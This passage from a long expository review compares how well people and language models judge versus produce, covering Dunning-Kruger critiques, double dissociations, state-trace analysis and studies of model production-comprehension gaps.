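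In *Balancing on the Creative Highwire*, Berg (2016) asked 339 circus professionals, some of them creators of acts and some managers, to predict how much audiences would like new acts, and compared their predictions with ratings from more than 13,000 audience members. Creators predicted the success of other people's new acts better than managers did, but had no such advantage when they judged their own.

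This pattern separates judging other people's work from judging one's own. Making circus acts seems to help people judge others' acts, as making the movement helped Casile and Giese's volunteers. But judging one's own work is harder, perhaps because the creator is attached to it or because she sees what she intended as well as what the audience will see.

Lebuda and Benedek's 2023 review, *A Systematic Framework of Creative Metacognition*, describes research on how people monitor their own creative thinking as still sparse. It also distinguishes judging a single idea from judging one's performance on a whole task. For example, someone might reliably pick the best of her ten ideas without knowing how the ten compare with other people's.

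### The argument that incompetence hides itself

Kruger and Dunning made the strongest psychological case for a tight link between doing and judging in *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999). They argue that in many areas, doing something well takes the same skill as recognising that it has been done well. For example, people need to know the rules of grammar both to write a grammatical sentence and to spot an ungrammatical one, so someone who doesn't know the rules will make mistakes and fail to notice them.

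Kruger and Dunning (1999) tested Cornell University students on humour, logic and grammar, and asked them to estimate how they compared with other students. On average, students in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile but placed themselves at the 62nd. In the grammar study, the bottom quarter scored at the 10th percentile and placed their ability at the 67th, while the top quarter scored at the 89th and placed theirs at the 72nd.

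These figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because much of the pattern would show up even if nobody had any insight, for example if every student ignored her own performance and guessed that she was at the 70th percentile.

| Group in the grammar study | Actual percentile | Students' estimate of their ability | Estimate if everyone guessed 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | 10th | 67th | 70th |
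| Top quarter | 89th | 72nd | 70th |

In this imaginary class, the worst students overestimate themselves by 60 points and the best underestimate themselves by 19. But the worst students are no worse at judging themselves than the best, since everyone uses the same useless method.

Krueger and Mueller (2002) made this objection in *Unskilled, Unaware, or Both?* They pointed first to regression to the mean. When two measures are imperfectly related, people who are extreme on one will on average be less extreme on the other. A student may land in the bottom quarter partly through bad luck on the test, which her estimate will not reflect. Second, most people consider themselves better than average, which raises estimates at every score level and makes the errors at the bottom look larger than those at the top. When Krueger and Mueller removed either effect statistically, the difference in errors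 between the bottom and the top disappeared.

Burson, Larrick and Klayman (2006) showed in *Skilled or Unskilled, but Still Unaware of It* that the pattern also depends on how hard the task is. On moderately difficult tasks, the best and worst performers judged their own rank about equally accurately. On harder tasks, the best performers were less accurate than the worst. If everyone finds a task difficult and guesses a low rank, the worst performers will be nearly right by accident.

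Kruger and Dunning's follow-up to their grammar study is more useful than their percentile results for comparing doing with judging, because it asked people to judge answers rather than guess their rank. They invited the best and worst students back and gave them other students' tests to mark. The worst students marked less accurately, and seeing better work did not lead them to lower their opinion of their own. In another study, students who received a short lesson in logic became better at recognising how badly they had done before the lesson.

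Researchers still dispute whether less able people judge themselves less accurately. Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020) reasoned that, if so, less able people's estimates should be scattered more widely around their true scores. In *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Is (Mostly) a Statistical Artefact*, they did not find this wider scatter in intelligence scores from 929 people. Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021) repeated the grammar and logic studies with several thousand people and compared mathematical models of how people estimate their own scores. In *A Rational Model of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, they concluded that low performers are less able to tell whether their answers are correct. The two results conflict less than the titles suggest, because statistical effects can produce most of the Dunning-Kruger pattern while a smaller difference in judgement remains.

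People often underestimate how well they can sing. In a survey that Pfordresher and Brown report, 59% of 1,105 students said that they could not imitate melodies, although estimates put the share of poor singers at 10 to 15%. To find more poor singers, Pfordresher and Brown recruited 39 students who said they could not imitate a tune. Only 4 of them sang poorly, a smaller share than among the 40 students not selected this way.

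### Where the two abilities go together

Kruger and Dunning restrict their argument to areas where doing something well depends mostly on knowing how. They acknowledge that many people, such as coaches, understand basketball very well but can't play it. This restriction fits the evidence. The link between judging and doing is probably closest in grammar and logic, where recognizing a wrong step is most of what it takes to correct it, and no physical skill is needed. Even there, people can fail to apply a rule they know.

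In gymnastics and basketball, people who perform seem to judge better, but physical limits restrict their performance without restricting their judgement, as with the paralysed dancer. Evidence on creative ideas also suggests a moderate link between producing and judging, which weakens when people evaluate their own work or use a different standard from the researchers.

The link between judging and doing is looser in singing, and its apparent strength depends on which kind of hearing researchers test. Pfordresher and Brown found no relationship between singing ability and the ability to tell two tones apart. Pfordresher and Nolan found a moderate relationship between singing ability and the ability to notice a wrong note in a melody, which draws on knowledge of how melodies go. Singers also need that knowledge, but people can compare two isolated tones without it.

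## When a gap between two tasks shows two separate abilities

Someone who immediately notices a wrong note but cannot sing the right one seems to have one ability and lack another. Psychologists who find gaps like this often say that the two abilities are separate. "Separate" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

### Four meanings of "separate"

Two tasks may draw on different knowledge. A diner can know how a good soufflé tastes without knowing when to take it out of the oven, and a cook can know when to take it out without knowing how a good one tastes.

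Two tasks may also use the same knowledge through different processes. In the same printed phone book, finding a friend's number takes seconds, but finding out whose number is on a scrap of paper may mean reading the whole book.

The two tasks may depend on different parts of the brain, so an injury can damage one ability and leave the other intact. People may also be able to train the abilities independently, so that practice at one doesn't improve the other.

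Two abilities can be separate in one way but not in another. If a restaurant has two kitchens, each with its own copy of the recipe book, a fire in one won't stop the cooking in the other, although both cooks follow the same recipes. A telegraph operator who knows the whole Morse alphabet may send quickly but receive slowly because he has only practised sending. His two skills need separate training but rely on the same alphabet.

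Chomsky's view that speaker and hearer share one competence is only about knowledge, so speaking and listening can still use different processes and brain tissue and be trained separately. For example, the Optimality Theory account of children's word order uses a single grammar for both and still predicts a gap between them.

### Why a one-way gap proves little

When someone does well at one task and badly at another, the second task may just be harder. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) describes Karl Lashley's studies of how brain damage affects what rats have learned. If a rat had learned a complicated maze, destroying more than 15% of its cortex seriously disturbed the habit, wherever the damage was, but a rat that had learned a simple maze could lose as much as 50% without any effect. A rat that had lost 30% would therefore manage the simple maze and fail the complicated one, but this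 wouldn't show that rats have separate abilities for simple and complicated mazes.

The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber made the same point in 1955 about people and animals with damage to the temporal lobes. If they can no longer tell objects apart by sight but still can by touch, sight may simply be more vulnerable to that damage. He called this pattern a simple dissociation.

Speaking could be a harder task than understanding, as a complicated maze is harder than a simple one. If saying a word takes everything that understanding it takes, plus retrieval and articulation, then a child with a weak grasp of a word may understand it without being able to say it. This explanation fits a gap of any size, as long as understanding is always ahead of speaking.

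A single case in the other direction can change how researchers explain a gap, as happened in memory research. In the 1950s surgeons removed parts of the temporal lobes from a patient known as HM. Afterwards he could hold a few numbers in mind briefly but could not form long-term memories of new events. One explanation was that information reaches long-term memory only through short-term memory, so long-term remembering requires everything short-term remembering does, and more. Around 1970 Tim Shallice and Elizabeth Warrington described a patient, KF, who could repeat back only about two digits but had normal long-term learning. If long-term memory were just the more demanding of the two, KF should have been worse at it than HM.

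### Double dissociations and what they rule out

In what Teuber called a double dissociation, one patient does task I normally but fails task II, and another does the reverse. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives speech as the prototypical example. Damage to Broca's area, in the frontal lobe, impairs speaking, and damage to Wernicke's area, further back, impairs understanding.

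People with Broca's aphasia speak haltingly and leave out small grammatical words. They also often misunderstand sentences such as "The girl that the boy is chasing is tall", in which only the grammar shows who is chasing whom. Yet in 1983 Linebarger, Schwartz and Saffran found that four patients with these problems could still tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones surprisingly well. So the ability to judge whether a sentence is grammatical may survive an injury that impairs both producing and understanding sentences.

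Researchers also look for double dissociations in healthy people by comparing two conditions of an experiment. Schmidt and Biafora (2023), in *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm*, define a double dissociation as one score rising between the conditions while the other falls. They prove that this cannot happen if both scores depend only on a single underlying quantity and neither ever falls when that quantity rises. For example, if a judging score and a producing score both depended only on how well people know a language, and neither fell as that knowledge increased, the two scores could not move in opposite directions.

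1. The judging score is higher in condition 2 than in condition 1. If q were the same or lower in condition 2, the judging score would be the same or lower too. So q must be higher in condition 2.
2. The producing score is lower in condition 2. By the same reasoning, q must be lower in condition 2.
3. Since q cannot be both higher and lower, at least one of the scores depends on something else.

The proof does not assume that the scores rise steadily or at the same rate. *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* (Schmidt, Wolkersdorfer and colleagues, 2026) compares such a score to a cheap barometer, whose needle may stick until someone taps the glass, as long as it doesn't systematically move the wrong way. For the same reason, a simple dissociation is weaker evidence. If judging improves and producing stays at 5%, q may have risen and the production test may have been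 too hard to show it.

Memory for words gives a clear double dissociation in healthy people. They recall more words from a list of common words than from a list of rare ones, but they recognize rare words better. A single strength for each word could not produce this, because scores on both tests rise with strength. But generation-recognition theory can explain it with one store of words, in which common words come to mind more easily during recall and rare words stand out more when people see them again. So people may be using the same knowledge in both tests, even though the results can't come from a single quantity.

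The proof doesn't identify the other quantity, which may be uninteresting. A music teacher with laryngitis can hear wrong notes but can't sing, and a colleague with blocked ears can sing a familiar song but misses a pupil's mistakes. Together they form a double dissociation, but nobody would infer that people have separate knowledge of melody for listening and singing.

### Two opposite gaps can come from one quantity

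Some pairs of cases look like double dissociations but are not. Suppose Anna scores 90% on a judging test and 70% on a producing test, while Ben scores 40% on judging and 50% on producing. Their gaps run in opposite directions, but Anna is ahead of Ben on both tests. She may simply know more, and judging scores may drop faster than producing scores as knowledge declines. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), describes the same problem in brain-damaged patients and calls it a resource artefact.

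Children's understanding is ahead of their speech for vocabulary but behind it for word order. These opposite gaps are not a double dissociation, because the scores come from different tests of different things. In the Dutch study of word order, two age groups took the same pair of tests, and the older children did better on both, as we would expect if both scores depended on one quantity, such as general knowledge of Dutch.

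### State-trace analysis

State-trace analysis extends this reasoning to any number of groups or conditions. *Evidence for a multidimensional account of cognitive and affective theory of mind* (Jarvis, Keage and colleagues, 2023) explains the method. The researcher plots each group as a point, with its score on one test along the bottom and its score on the other up the side. If a single quantity determines both scores, and both rise with it, all the points must lie on one rising curve, which can have any shape.

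In the invented table below, four groups of language learners take a judging test and a producing test. The judging scores are the same in both scenarios.

| Group | Judging | Producing, scenario 1 | Producing, scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 5% | 5% |
| B | 75% | 12% | 40% |
| C | 85% | 30% | 20% |
| D | 95% | 70% | 70% |

In scenario 1, each group that judges better also produces better. The gap between the two scores ranges from 63 points in group B to 25 in group D, but one quantity could account for all the scores. In scenario 2, group C judges better than group B but produces worse, so no rising curve passes through both points. Perhaps group B spent a month practising conversation while group C listened to the radio.

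Scores contain random error, so a small dip between two groups may be due to chance. To check, researchers fit the rising curve closest to the points and calculate how often chance alone would put the points at least that far from it.

Jarvis and colleagues applied the method to theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think and feel. Two influential studies had found that some groups did worse than others at questions about feelings but not at questions about beliefs, or the other way round. But the group averages in those studies fit a single rising curve. Jarvis and colleagues then tested 114 healthy people aged 60 to 85, who watched short scenes and answered questions about what the characters were doing, thinking and feeling. Their scores clearly departed from a single curve. The published dissociations were weak evidence for separate abilities, though that conclusion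 may well be right.

The method has also helped researchers study how people judge sentences. In *In Search of the Factors Behind Naive Sentence Judgments*, Langsford, Stephens and colleagues (2019) asked people to rate some sentences for overall acceptability and others only for whether their structure was grammatical. People were more lenient about acceptability when the verb agreed with the wrong noun, as in "The key to the cabinets are on the table". They were more lenient about grammar when clauses were nested inside each other, as in "The rat that the cat that the dog chased bit died". The differences ran in opposite directions, like Anna's and Ben's, but the ratings were consistent with a single factor.

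Finding one factor doesn't establish that there is only one. Langsford and colleagues simulated ratings that depended on two factors, and when the two were correlated above about 0.9, the analysis often failed to detect both. Speaking and understanding probably improve together in most children, so testing whether they are separate abilities requires conditions that should affect one much more than the other, such as practice at speaking alone.

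### A double dissociation in a network without separate modules

Even a real double dissociation does not show that the mind has a separate component for each task. The best-known demonstration uses a neural network that pronounces written words. *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) examined the effects of damaging this network in different places.

The network imitates deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that follows brain injury. People with it may read "cheer" as "laugh", and they read concrete words much better than abstract ones. One patient, PW, read 67% of concrete words and 13% of abstract words. CAV, a patient with a different and very unusual disorder, read 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract ones. A natural inference is that the brain stores the two kinds of word separately.

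The network in Plaut and Shallice's *Effects of Word Abstractness in a Connectionist Model of Deep Dyslexia* (1991) learned 40 words, in pairs such as "tart" and "tact" that differ by one letter. It worked out a word's meaning from its letters, then its sounds from the meaning. Each meaning was a set of features from a list of 98, such as being alive or being found in woods. Concrete words had 18.2 features on average and abstract words 4.7, because it is easier to list facts about a tart than about tact.

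The network processed every word in the same two stages. Direct connections turned the letters into a rough pattern of features of meaning. A loop of "clean-up" units then adjusted the pattern until it matched the meaning of a word the network had learned. Concrete words had more features, which gave the loop more input, so it helped them more. Abstract words depended mainly on the direct connections.

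Plaut and Shallice then removed random sets of the network's connections, repeating each kind of damage 50 times. The table shows the share of words the network still read correctly after two of these kinds of damage.

| Damage | Concrete words | Abstract words |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the connections leading from the letters | 53% | 25% |
| 70% of the connections leading into the clean-up units | 28% | 43% |

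This is a double dissociation in the strict sense. The score for concrete words falls from the first row to the second, and the score for abstract words rises. Yet no part of the network is reserved for either kind of word.

The result is compatible with Schmidt and Biafora's proof because the network's scores depend on two quantities, the condition of the direct connections and the condition of the clean-up loop. Both affect both kinds of word, but by different amounts, so the existence of two quantities does not imply one module for each task. In people, a double dissociation between judging and producing might likewise mean only that both depend on memory and attention, judging more on one and producing more on the other.

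Bullinaria thinks his disagreement with Plaut is mostly about terminology. He and Nick Chater had concluded in 1995 that a network with no specialised parts can produce only one-way dissociations, apart from artefacts in very small networks. One could reply to Plaut that the clean-up loop is a specialised part, although it specialises in tidying up meanings, not in concrete words. Bullinaria later found an exception to the 1995 conclusion, involving common words with irregular pronunciations and rare words with regular ones.

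Chance can also produce apparent double dissociations. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* reports a simulation in which they appeared in a network with a single mechanism, as the two ends of the bell curve of its performance. If researchers damage a network hundreds of times, a few cases will do unusually badly on one task and a few on the other. Researchers who search clinics for rare patients may be picking out cases like these. Plaut raised a similar worry about studies of single patients, because damage of the same kind and amount had varying effects on his network.

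Davies, who defends the use of double dissociations, accepts that they don't logically guarantee separate modules. He argues that psychologists use them as scientists use other data, to choose the best available explanation, and that computer models have added new explanations to choose from. Separate modules may still be the best explanation. *Is there a semantic system for abstract words?* uses evidence from patients and brain imaging to argue that abstract words involve a system that concrete words don't need.

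Sometimes it is fairly clear that an injury has cut off access to knowledge without destroying it. People with pure alexia can write well but can hardly read, and may not be able to read even a note they have just written. Many of them recognise a word when someone spells it aloud, so they still know its spelling, even though they seem to produce words without comprehending them. They have lost the ability to use that knowledge when they see the letters.

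### Do speaking and understanding share machinery?

In 2013 Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod published a theory in which speaking and understanding are closely interwoven. Before saying a word, a speaker predicts how it will sound and what it will mean, then compares the prediction with what she actually says, which lets her catch slips quickly. A listener covertly imitates the speaker, using the system he would use to say the sentence himself, and so predicts what is coming next. On this theory, someone who hears "I take my coffee with milk and" predicts "sugar" partly by preparing to say it.

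The main objection to Pickering and Garrod's theory is that people with damaged speech often understand well. In a commentary, Gregory Hickok accepted that listeners make predictions but doubted that these come from the system for speaking. They could come from long experience of hearing which words follow which. Pickering and Garrod also allow for this kind of prediction, which makes it hard to say what evidence from patients would count against their theory. Lenneberg's boy doesn't settle the question either, since he may have been able to plan sentences that he couldn't pronounce.

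*A developmental perspective on the integration of language production and comprehension* (2013), another commentary on the theory, agrees that studies of children show links between production and comprehension, but only for particular language skills and during particular periods of development. Findings from adults may therefore not apply to two-year-olds.

Brain imaging supports the idea that speaking and listening share a system for grammar, at least in adults. A brain region usually responds less when it does the same thing twice. In a 2012 study, Katrien Segaert and colleagues scanned people while they described pictures or listened to descriptions. Some sentences repeated the grammatical structure of the one before. Repeated structures produced a weaker response in parts of the left frontal and temporal lobes and in an area involved in planning movement. The reduction was just as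 large when a person heard a structure and then used it as when they used it twice. If speaking and listening relied on different neurons in those regions, hearing a structure should not have reduced the response when the person then used it.

In 2022 Laura Giglio and colleagues compared people producing and hearing phrases of increasing length. The same left frontal and temporal regions responded in both tasks, but the frontal region was more active in speaking and the temporal region in listening. Two abilities can therefore share brain tissue and use it unequally, as the two kinds of word did in Plaut's network. This evidence is indirect, because brain scans measure blood flow in patches that contain many neurons. It also concerns grammatical structure and doesn't cover retrieving words or moving the mouth.

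### Does practice at one improve the other?

In an experiment published in 2018, Elise Hopman and Maryellen MacDonald taught adults an invented language. They randomly assigned people to practise either producing phrases or understanding them, and tried to make the two kinds of practice equally demanding of attention. The people who had practised producing did better on later comprehension tests, both of vocabulary and of grammatical links between words. Their advantage on grammar remained after the researchers allowed for how much vocabulary each person had learned.

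This is strong evidence that people used what they learned by speaking when they listened, and it is hard to explain if speaking and listening rely on entirely separate stores of knowledge. Producing a phrase may be better practice because the learner has to retrieve every word and ending, while a listener can often guess the meaning from a word or two.

But practice can also be specific to one skill. In a 1997 study by Robert DeKeyser, 61 people learned the rules of an invented language and then practised them for several weeks, some rules by understanding sentences and others by producing them. For each rule, they became faster and more accurate mainly at the skill they had practised. The two studies would be consistent if people learn a rule once and can then use it both to understand and to produce sentences, but have to practise each skill to become fast at it. This is a guess, because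 the studies also differ in length, materials and measures.

When practice at one task improves another, the two must have something in common, even if it is only confidence or attention. When it doesn't, they may still have something in common, because the practice may have been too short or the second test too insensitive to detect an improvement.

### Four human cases

The table applies the four meanings to child language, memory, criticism and singing.

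| Case | Different knowledge? | Different processes? | Different brain tissue? | Separately trainable? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking and understanding in children | Not shown; one grammar can explain the word-order gap | Probably | Partly, judging by adults | Partly, judging by adults | Probably one body of knowledge, used in two ways |
| Recall and recognition | Not needed to explain the results | Yes; recall adds a search | Disputed | Unclear | One store, reached in different ways |
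| Making and criticising | Often, at least in part | Yes | Unknown | Partly; performing can improve judging | Separate for noticing faults, much less so for prescribing remedies |
| Singing and hearing pitch | Knowledge of melody is probably shared | Yes | Yes, at least for control of the voice | Partly; training has improved hearing without improving singing | Separate processes with a moderate link |

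The entry "disputed" refers to patients with damage to the hippocampus. Researchers disagree about whether this damage always harms recognition as much as it harms recall.

Singing is the strongest candidate for a double dissociation, because some people sing poorly but hear pitch well, while a few show the reverse. Those few could be due to chance, since any two imperfect tests will put a couple of people in that group. The Mandarin speakers with amusia are better evidence, unless their accurate tones come from habit.

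Of the four, only criticism has different knowledge as its obvious explanation, at least while the critic is just noticing faults.

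## Whether language models show the human asymmetry

People seem to rely on partly different processes to speak and to understand. A language model uses the same weights, the numbers set during training, both to write a poem and to answer a question about one. Whether it is better at judging than at producing depends heavily on how researchers measure the two.

### Three measurements from one set of weights

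Researchers can sample text from a model one token at a time, ask it a question about a text, or compare the probabilities it assigns to finished sentences. They calculate a sentence's probability by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to each token, given the tokens before it.

Generating text is producing, and answering a question about a text is judging. Sentence probability is harder to classify. It seems to measure production, because it is the chance that the model would write exactly that sentence if it sampled freely. But researchers use it to check which of two sentences the model gives the higher probability, and that comparison resembles judging.

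The comparison works best when the two sentences differ in one word:

P(Every child has studied) / P(Every child have studied) = [P(has | Every child) / P(have | Every child)] × [P(studied | Every child has) / P(studied | Every child have)]

The probability of "Every child" appears in both sentences and cancels out. What remains depends mostly on whether the verb fits.

A model can pass this kind of test and still write badly. Suppose that after "The archer released the", a poorly trained model gives "arrow" a probability of 0.2% and "interview" 0.1%. It favours the right word but would write "arrow" only about once in 500 attempts.

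### When answers and probabilities disagree

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* compared sentence probabilities with answers to prompts in six models, the largest of them versions of GPT-3.5. In one experiment, Hu and Levy gave a model the words "A butterfly is a flying insect with four large" and recorded the probability of "wings". They then put the same words inside a question about which word was most likely to come next and recorded the probability again. The two probabilities differed, though they would be the same for a model that could report its own predictions perfectly.

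In the other experiments, the models had to favour a plausible ending over an implausible one, or a grammatical sentence over an ungrammatical one. The models' probabilities nearly always did at least as well as their answers, and the two agreed less as the question moved further from predicting the next word.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) put the question more directly, for instance by asking a model which of two sentences it was more likely to produce. The answers were not evidence that the model had any special insight into its own probabilities.

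The models Hu and Levy tested are now old, and newer results are mixed. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024), by Hu and Frank, attributes poor answers from smaller models to the extra demands of answering a question, which should matter less as models improve. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) also finds that asking works only with sufficiently large models, but that it can then be more reliable than probabilities for sentences unlike those the model usually writes.

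Probabilities also do worse when there is no matching sentence to cancel out irrelevant differences. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) looked at general statements such as "Mosquitoes carry malaria". The models' answers matched people's ratings better than the models' probabilities did, probably because the probabilities also reflected how common and how long the words were.

*Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found higher accuracy for answers on inferences such as the one from "some" to "not all". But it counted a response as accurate whenever the model accepted the inference, so a model that agreed too readily would have scored well.

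Neither method is always better, and researchers often can't choose between them. OpenAI stopped providing arbitrary token probabilities for one of the GPT-3.5 models two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper. For many commercial models, outsiders can study only generated text and answers.

### Which human causes exist in a model

Several of the reasons why people produce less well than they judge do not apply to a language model, or apply only in part.

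A text model has no mouth to control, so articulation plays no role.

Language models also lack the human form of retrieval difficulty. A person may know the word "Canberra" and be unable to recall it. A model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary at every step, so the right word is always a candidate, and the model can miss it only by producing another one.

Speakers have to find the next word quickly or leave an awkward pause. Models have a rough counterpart to this time pressure, because they do a fixed amount of calculation for each token, however hard the choice. But they often correct their mistakes if they can write out their reasoning before answering, as Hu and Levy point out. Each extra token brings more calculation, which is something like extra time. This weakens the linguist Roni Katzir's 2023 argument that extra time is of no use to a model because its calculation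 per token is fixed, and that its failures show what it lacks.

Communicative intention is the most disputed item. Someone who says "him" usually has a particular man in mind, which may be why children use pronouns correctly before they understand the pronouns other people use. Marklová and colleagues think that language models have no communicative intentions in the traditional sense, although training them to be helpful makes their output look as if they do. In most experiments the researcher supplies the goal, so the model never has to choose what to communicate.

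The need to choose one word among many is fully present in language models, which do this at every step. Alexander Clark's doctoral thesis *Unsupervised Language Acquisition* (2001) shows how this need could make production differ from comprehension even if both use the same knowledge. It treats a language as one probability distribution over pairs of sentences and meanings. Understanding is then a search for likely meanings given a sentence, and speaking is a search for likely sentences given a meaning.

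Suppose a child has heard her parents name dogs 200 times:

| | Called "dog" | Called "puppy" |
|---|---|---|
| Young dog | 80 | 20 |
| Adult dog | 100 | 0 |

If a child hears "puppy", she can be certain that it means a young dog. If she sees a young dog and follows her parents' habits, she will say "puppy" only 20% of the time. An experimenter testing the word would record 100% for comprehension and 20% for production, both from a single table.

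The 20% is a failure only because the experimenter wanted "puppy", since "dog" would also have been correct. Peyrichou (2026) makes a related point about formal grammars in *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry*, which argues without experiments that generating some grammatical string is trivial and becomes hard only when the string has to meet further conditions. Someone analysing a string can't choose which string to analyse. So we should expect a model to seem worse at producing when a test accepts only one particular word than when it accepts any sensible answer.

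### Is producing harder for a model?

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Language production is harder than comprehension for children and language models*, proposed that the gap in children arises because a speaker has to select one particular word, while a listener usually has to find the right response in a fairly restricted situation. Language models face the same difference between the tasks but have no muscles to control and no urge to communicate. If they also show the gap, then the gap can arise without those factors.

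The researchers found the gap both in models trained only on text and in vision–language models, which also process images. As in children, the gap was smaller in models with more training, and larger for predicates (words such as verbs and adjectives) than for nouns. They published this as a one-page conference abstract that has no figures and doesn't explain how they measured comprehension in a model, so it is hard to tell how large the gap was or how closely its size followed the pattern in children.

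The gap shrinks with training, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because almost any learner who masters both tasks will show something similar. In the earlier calculation about recall, someone whose right answer had a strength of 2 chose correctly 92% of the time from two options and 12% from 1,000. If learning raises the strength to 4, the scores become almost 100% and about 76%. The gap falls from 80 points to 24 because the score on the easier test cannot rise above 100%.

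Sieker and Zarrieß tested 14 models as speakers and listeners on the same material, including short German stories in which one small word was right and another odd, such as "the sun" rather than "a sun". As a speaker, the model chose between two words to fill a gap. As a listener, it labelled the completed sentence appropriate or not. Guessing would give 50% on either task, so a difference in scores cannot come from one task having more options. The table shows six models that nearly always answered in the required format.

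| Model | Judging the sentence | Choosing the word |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 100% | 78% |
| Phi-4 | 92% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 67% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82% | 100% |

Three of the models were clearly better at judging than at producing. GPT-4.1 was about equally good at both, and the other two were better at producing. Those two always chose the right word but misjudged 14% and 18% of the sentences.

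Much of the models' advantage in judging seems to come from a preference for writing "a" whether or not it fits, perhaps because the story has just used it. When the right word was "the", most of the 14 models judged the sentences almost perfectly but often chose "the" no more than half the time. When the right word was "a", many chose it nearly every time and the gap largely disappeared. This is competition between words, but the difficulty comes from one strongly preferred word rather than the number of alternatives.

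The researchers used one wording of each question, so a different wording might have changed the size of the gaps. On logic puzzles, several models also failed to answer in the required format, which can make a model look less able than it is. Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to judge only 5% of the conclusions correctly, but only 5% of its judgments were readable.

### What a model learns from speech to children

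The text a model learns from can also affect producing and judging differently. Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2026), in *Child-directed speech facilitates production, not comprehension, in BabyLMs*, trained small models from scratch on about 10 million words each, roughly what a child hears between the ages of two and five. One model learned from recordings of adults talking to children, one from invented dialogues in the same style, one from educational web pages, and one only from web sentences of at most six words.

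To test production, the researchers gave each model 100 sentence beginnings and had it complete each one three times. Half of the beginnings were common in children's speech ("I like to play with my") and half on the web ("It is interesting to note that"). The researchers left out beginnings that were common in the training text, so that models could not simply repeat that text. They checked a larger language model's marking against that of experts, then used it to mark each sentence as acceptable or not.

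The comprehension score is how often a model assigned the higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair, where guessing gives 50%. The table leaves out one model, trained on a mixture of sources.

| Training text | Acceptable endings, children's beginnings | Acceptable endings, web beginnings | Pairs on many points of grammar | Pairs on agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech to children | 92.8% | 44.1% | 63.7% | 58.6% |
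| Invented dialogues | 91.4% | 61.8% | 61.3% | 57.4% |
| Short web sentences | 59.9% | 38.2% | 61.9% | 52.9% |
| Web pages | 44.1% | 21.1% | 68.0% | 91.0% |

The models trained on speech to children and on web pages form a double dissociation, since each beats the other on one kind of test. A single quantity could not determine both scores, but, as with the music teachers, the second quantity may not be very interesting.

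Sentence length is one possible explanation. The model trained on web pages wrote sentences of 15 to 20 words, while the one trained on speech to children wrote short ones. If each word has a 5% chance of spoiling a sentence, a 6-word sentence has a 74% chance of being correct and a 17-word sentence only 42%. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the model trained on short web sentences also wrote short ones and still did worse than the model trained on speech to children.

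The models also differ in how widely they spread their probability. After "Give me the", the most likely word for the model trained on speech to children was "one", at 17%, while the web model's most likely word had 6.6%. The first model's spread was equivalent to choosing among about 64 equally likely words, compared with about 170 for the web model. But concentrating probability on a few words isn't enough by itself, since the model trained on short web sentences was more concentrated on average and still completed the sentences less well.

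The title's claim about comprehension needs more caution because none of these models had to work out what a sentence meant. The pairs measure which sentence a model would be more likely to write, so they draw on the same probabilities as the sentence endings. The researchers have shown that two tests of one probability distribution can give different results, as with the archer's arrow. The gap between the model trained on speech to children and the web model also varied between sets of pairs. On a set limited to words that children hear, the model trained on speech to children scored 73.8% and the web model 76.6%.

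### Changes of preference and probability

Some human differences between speaking and understanding are differences of preference, with no right answer. Lam, Zeng and colleagues (2025) studied one involving verbs and pronouns in *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility*. After "John infuriated Bill", people who continue the story tend to mention John next, because he caused the anger. After "John praised Bill", they tend to mention Bill, who presumably did something to deserve it. If the next sentence already begins with "He", people become more likely to take it to mean John in both cases.

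This is because speakers use pronouns more often for the subject of the previous sentence. Suppose that after "John praised Bill", speakers mention John next 30% of the time and Bill 70% of the time, and that they use "he" for 80% of mentions of John but 40% of mentions of Bill. Then "he" refers to John in 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% of all continuations and to Bill in 0.7 × 0.4 = 28%. Someone who hears "he" should give John a probability of 24 / (24 + 28), or about 46%, up from 30% before the pronoun.

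Token probabilities cannot show whether a model has the human asymmetry, because "he" could refer to either man. The researchers therefore prompted four models on 541 items made from 271 verbs, using four ways of asking. They had the models continue the story, as people do, choose between subject and object, or answer a yes/no question about whether the subject would come next. They also measured the probability of "Yes" as the answer to such a question.

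Only six of the 16 combinations of model and prompt showed the human tendency to favour John more when the pronoun was present. The closest match was LLaMA-70B, the larger of two Meta models, with the yes/no question. The figures are differences in percentage points.

| | People | LLaMA-70B |
|---|---|---|
| How much "He" raises the choice of John after verbs like "infuriate" | 16.8 | 20.8 |
| How much "He" raises it after verbs like "praise" | 35.2 | 31.0 |
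| Difference between the two kinds of verb, without "He" | 47.2 | 19.4 |
| Difference between the two kinds of verb, with "He" | 28.8 | 9.2 |

The effect of the pronoun was about as large as in people, but the effect of the verb was less than half as large. Lam and colleagues treat the match as an isolated case. The smaller LLaMA model did worse, and Qwen never showed the human difference.

The result depends on the prompt. The yes/no question worked best for most of the models, but with it the model only answers a question about who will come next and does not write the story. Having the model continue the story, as people did, came closest to producing and generally gave the least human-like results. So the best evidence for a human-like difference between producing and interpreting comes mostly from two kinds of judging.

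The rescored poems described at the start also have no right or wrong answers. Marklová and colleagues used poems about 1,089 animals and pairs of animals, and measured how much the probability of each token changed between the writing prompt and the rating prompt. If a token had a probability of 40% under the writing prompt and 36% under the rating prompt, the distance was 0.04.

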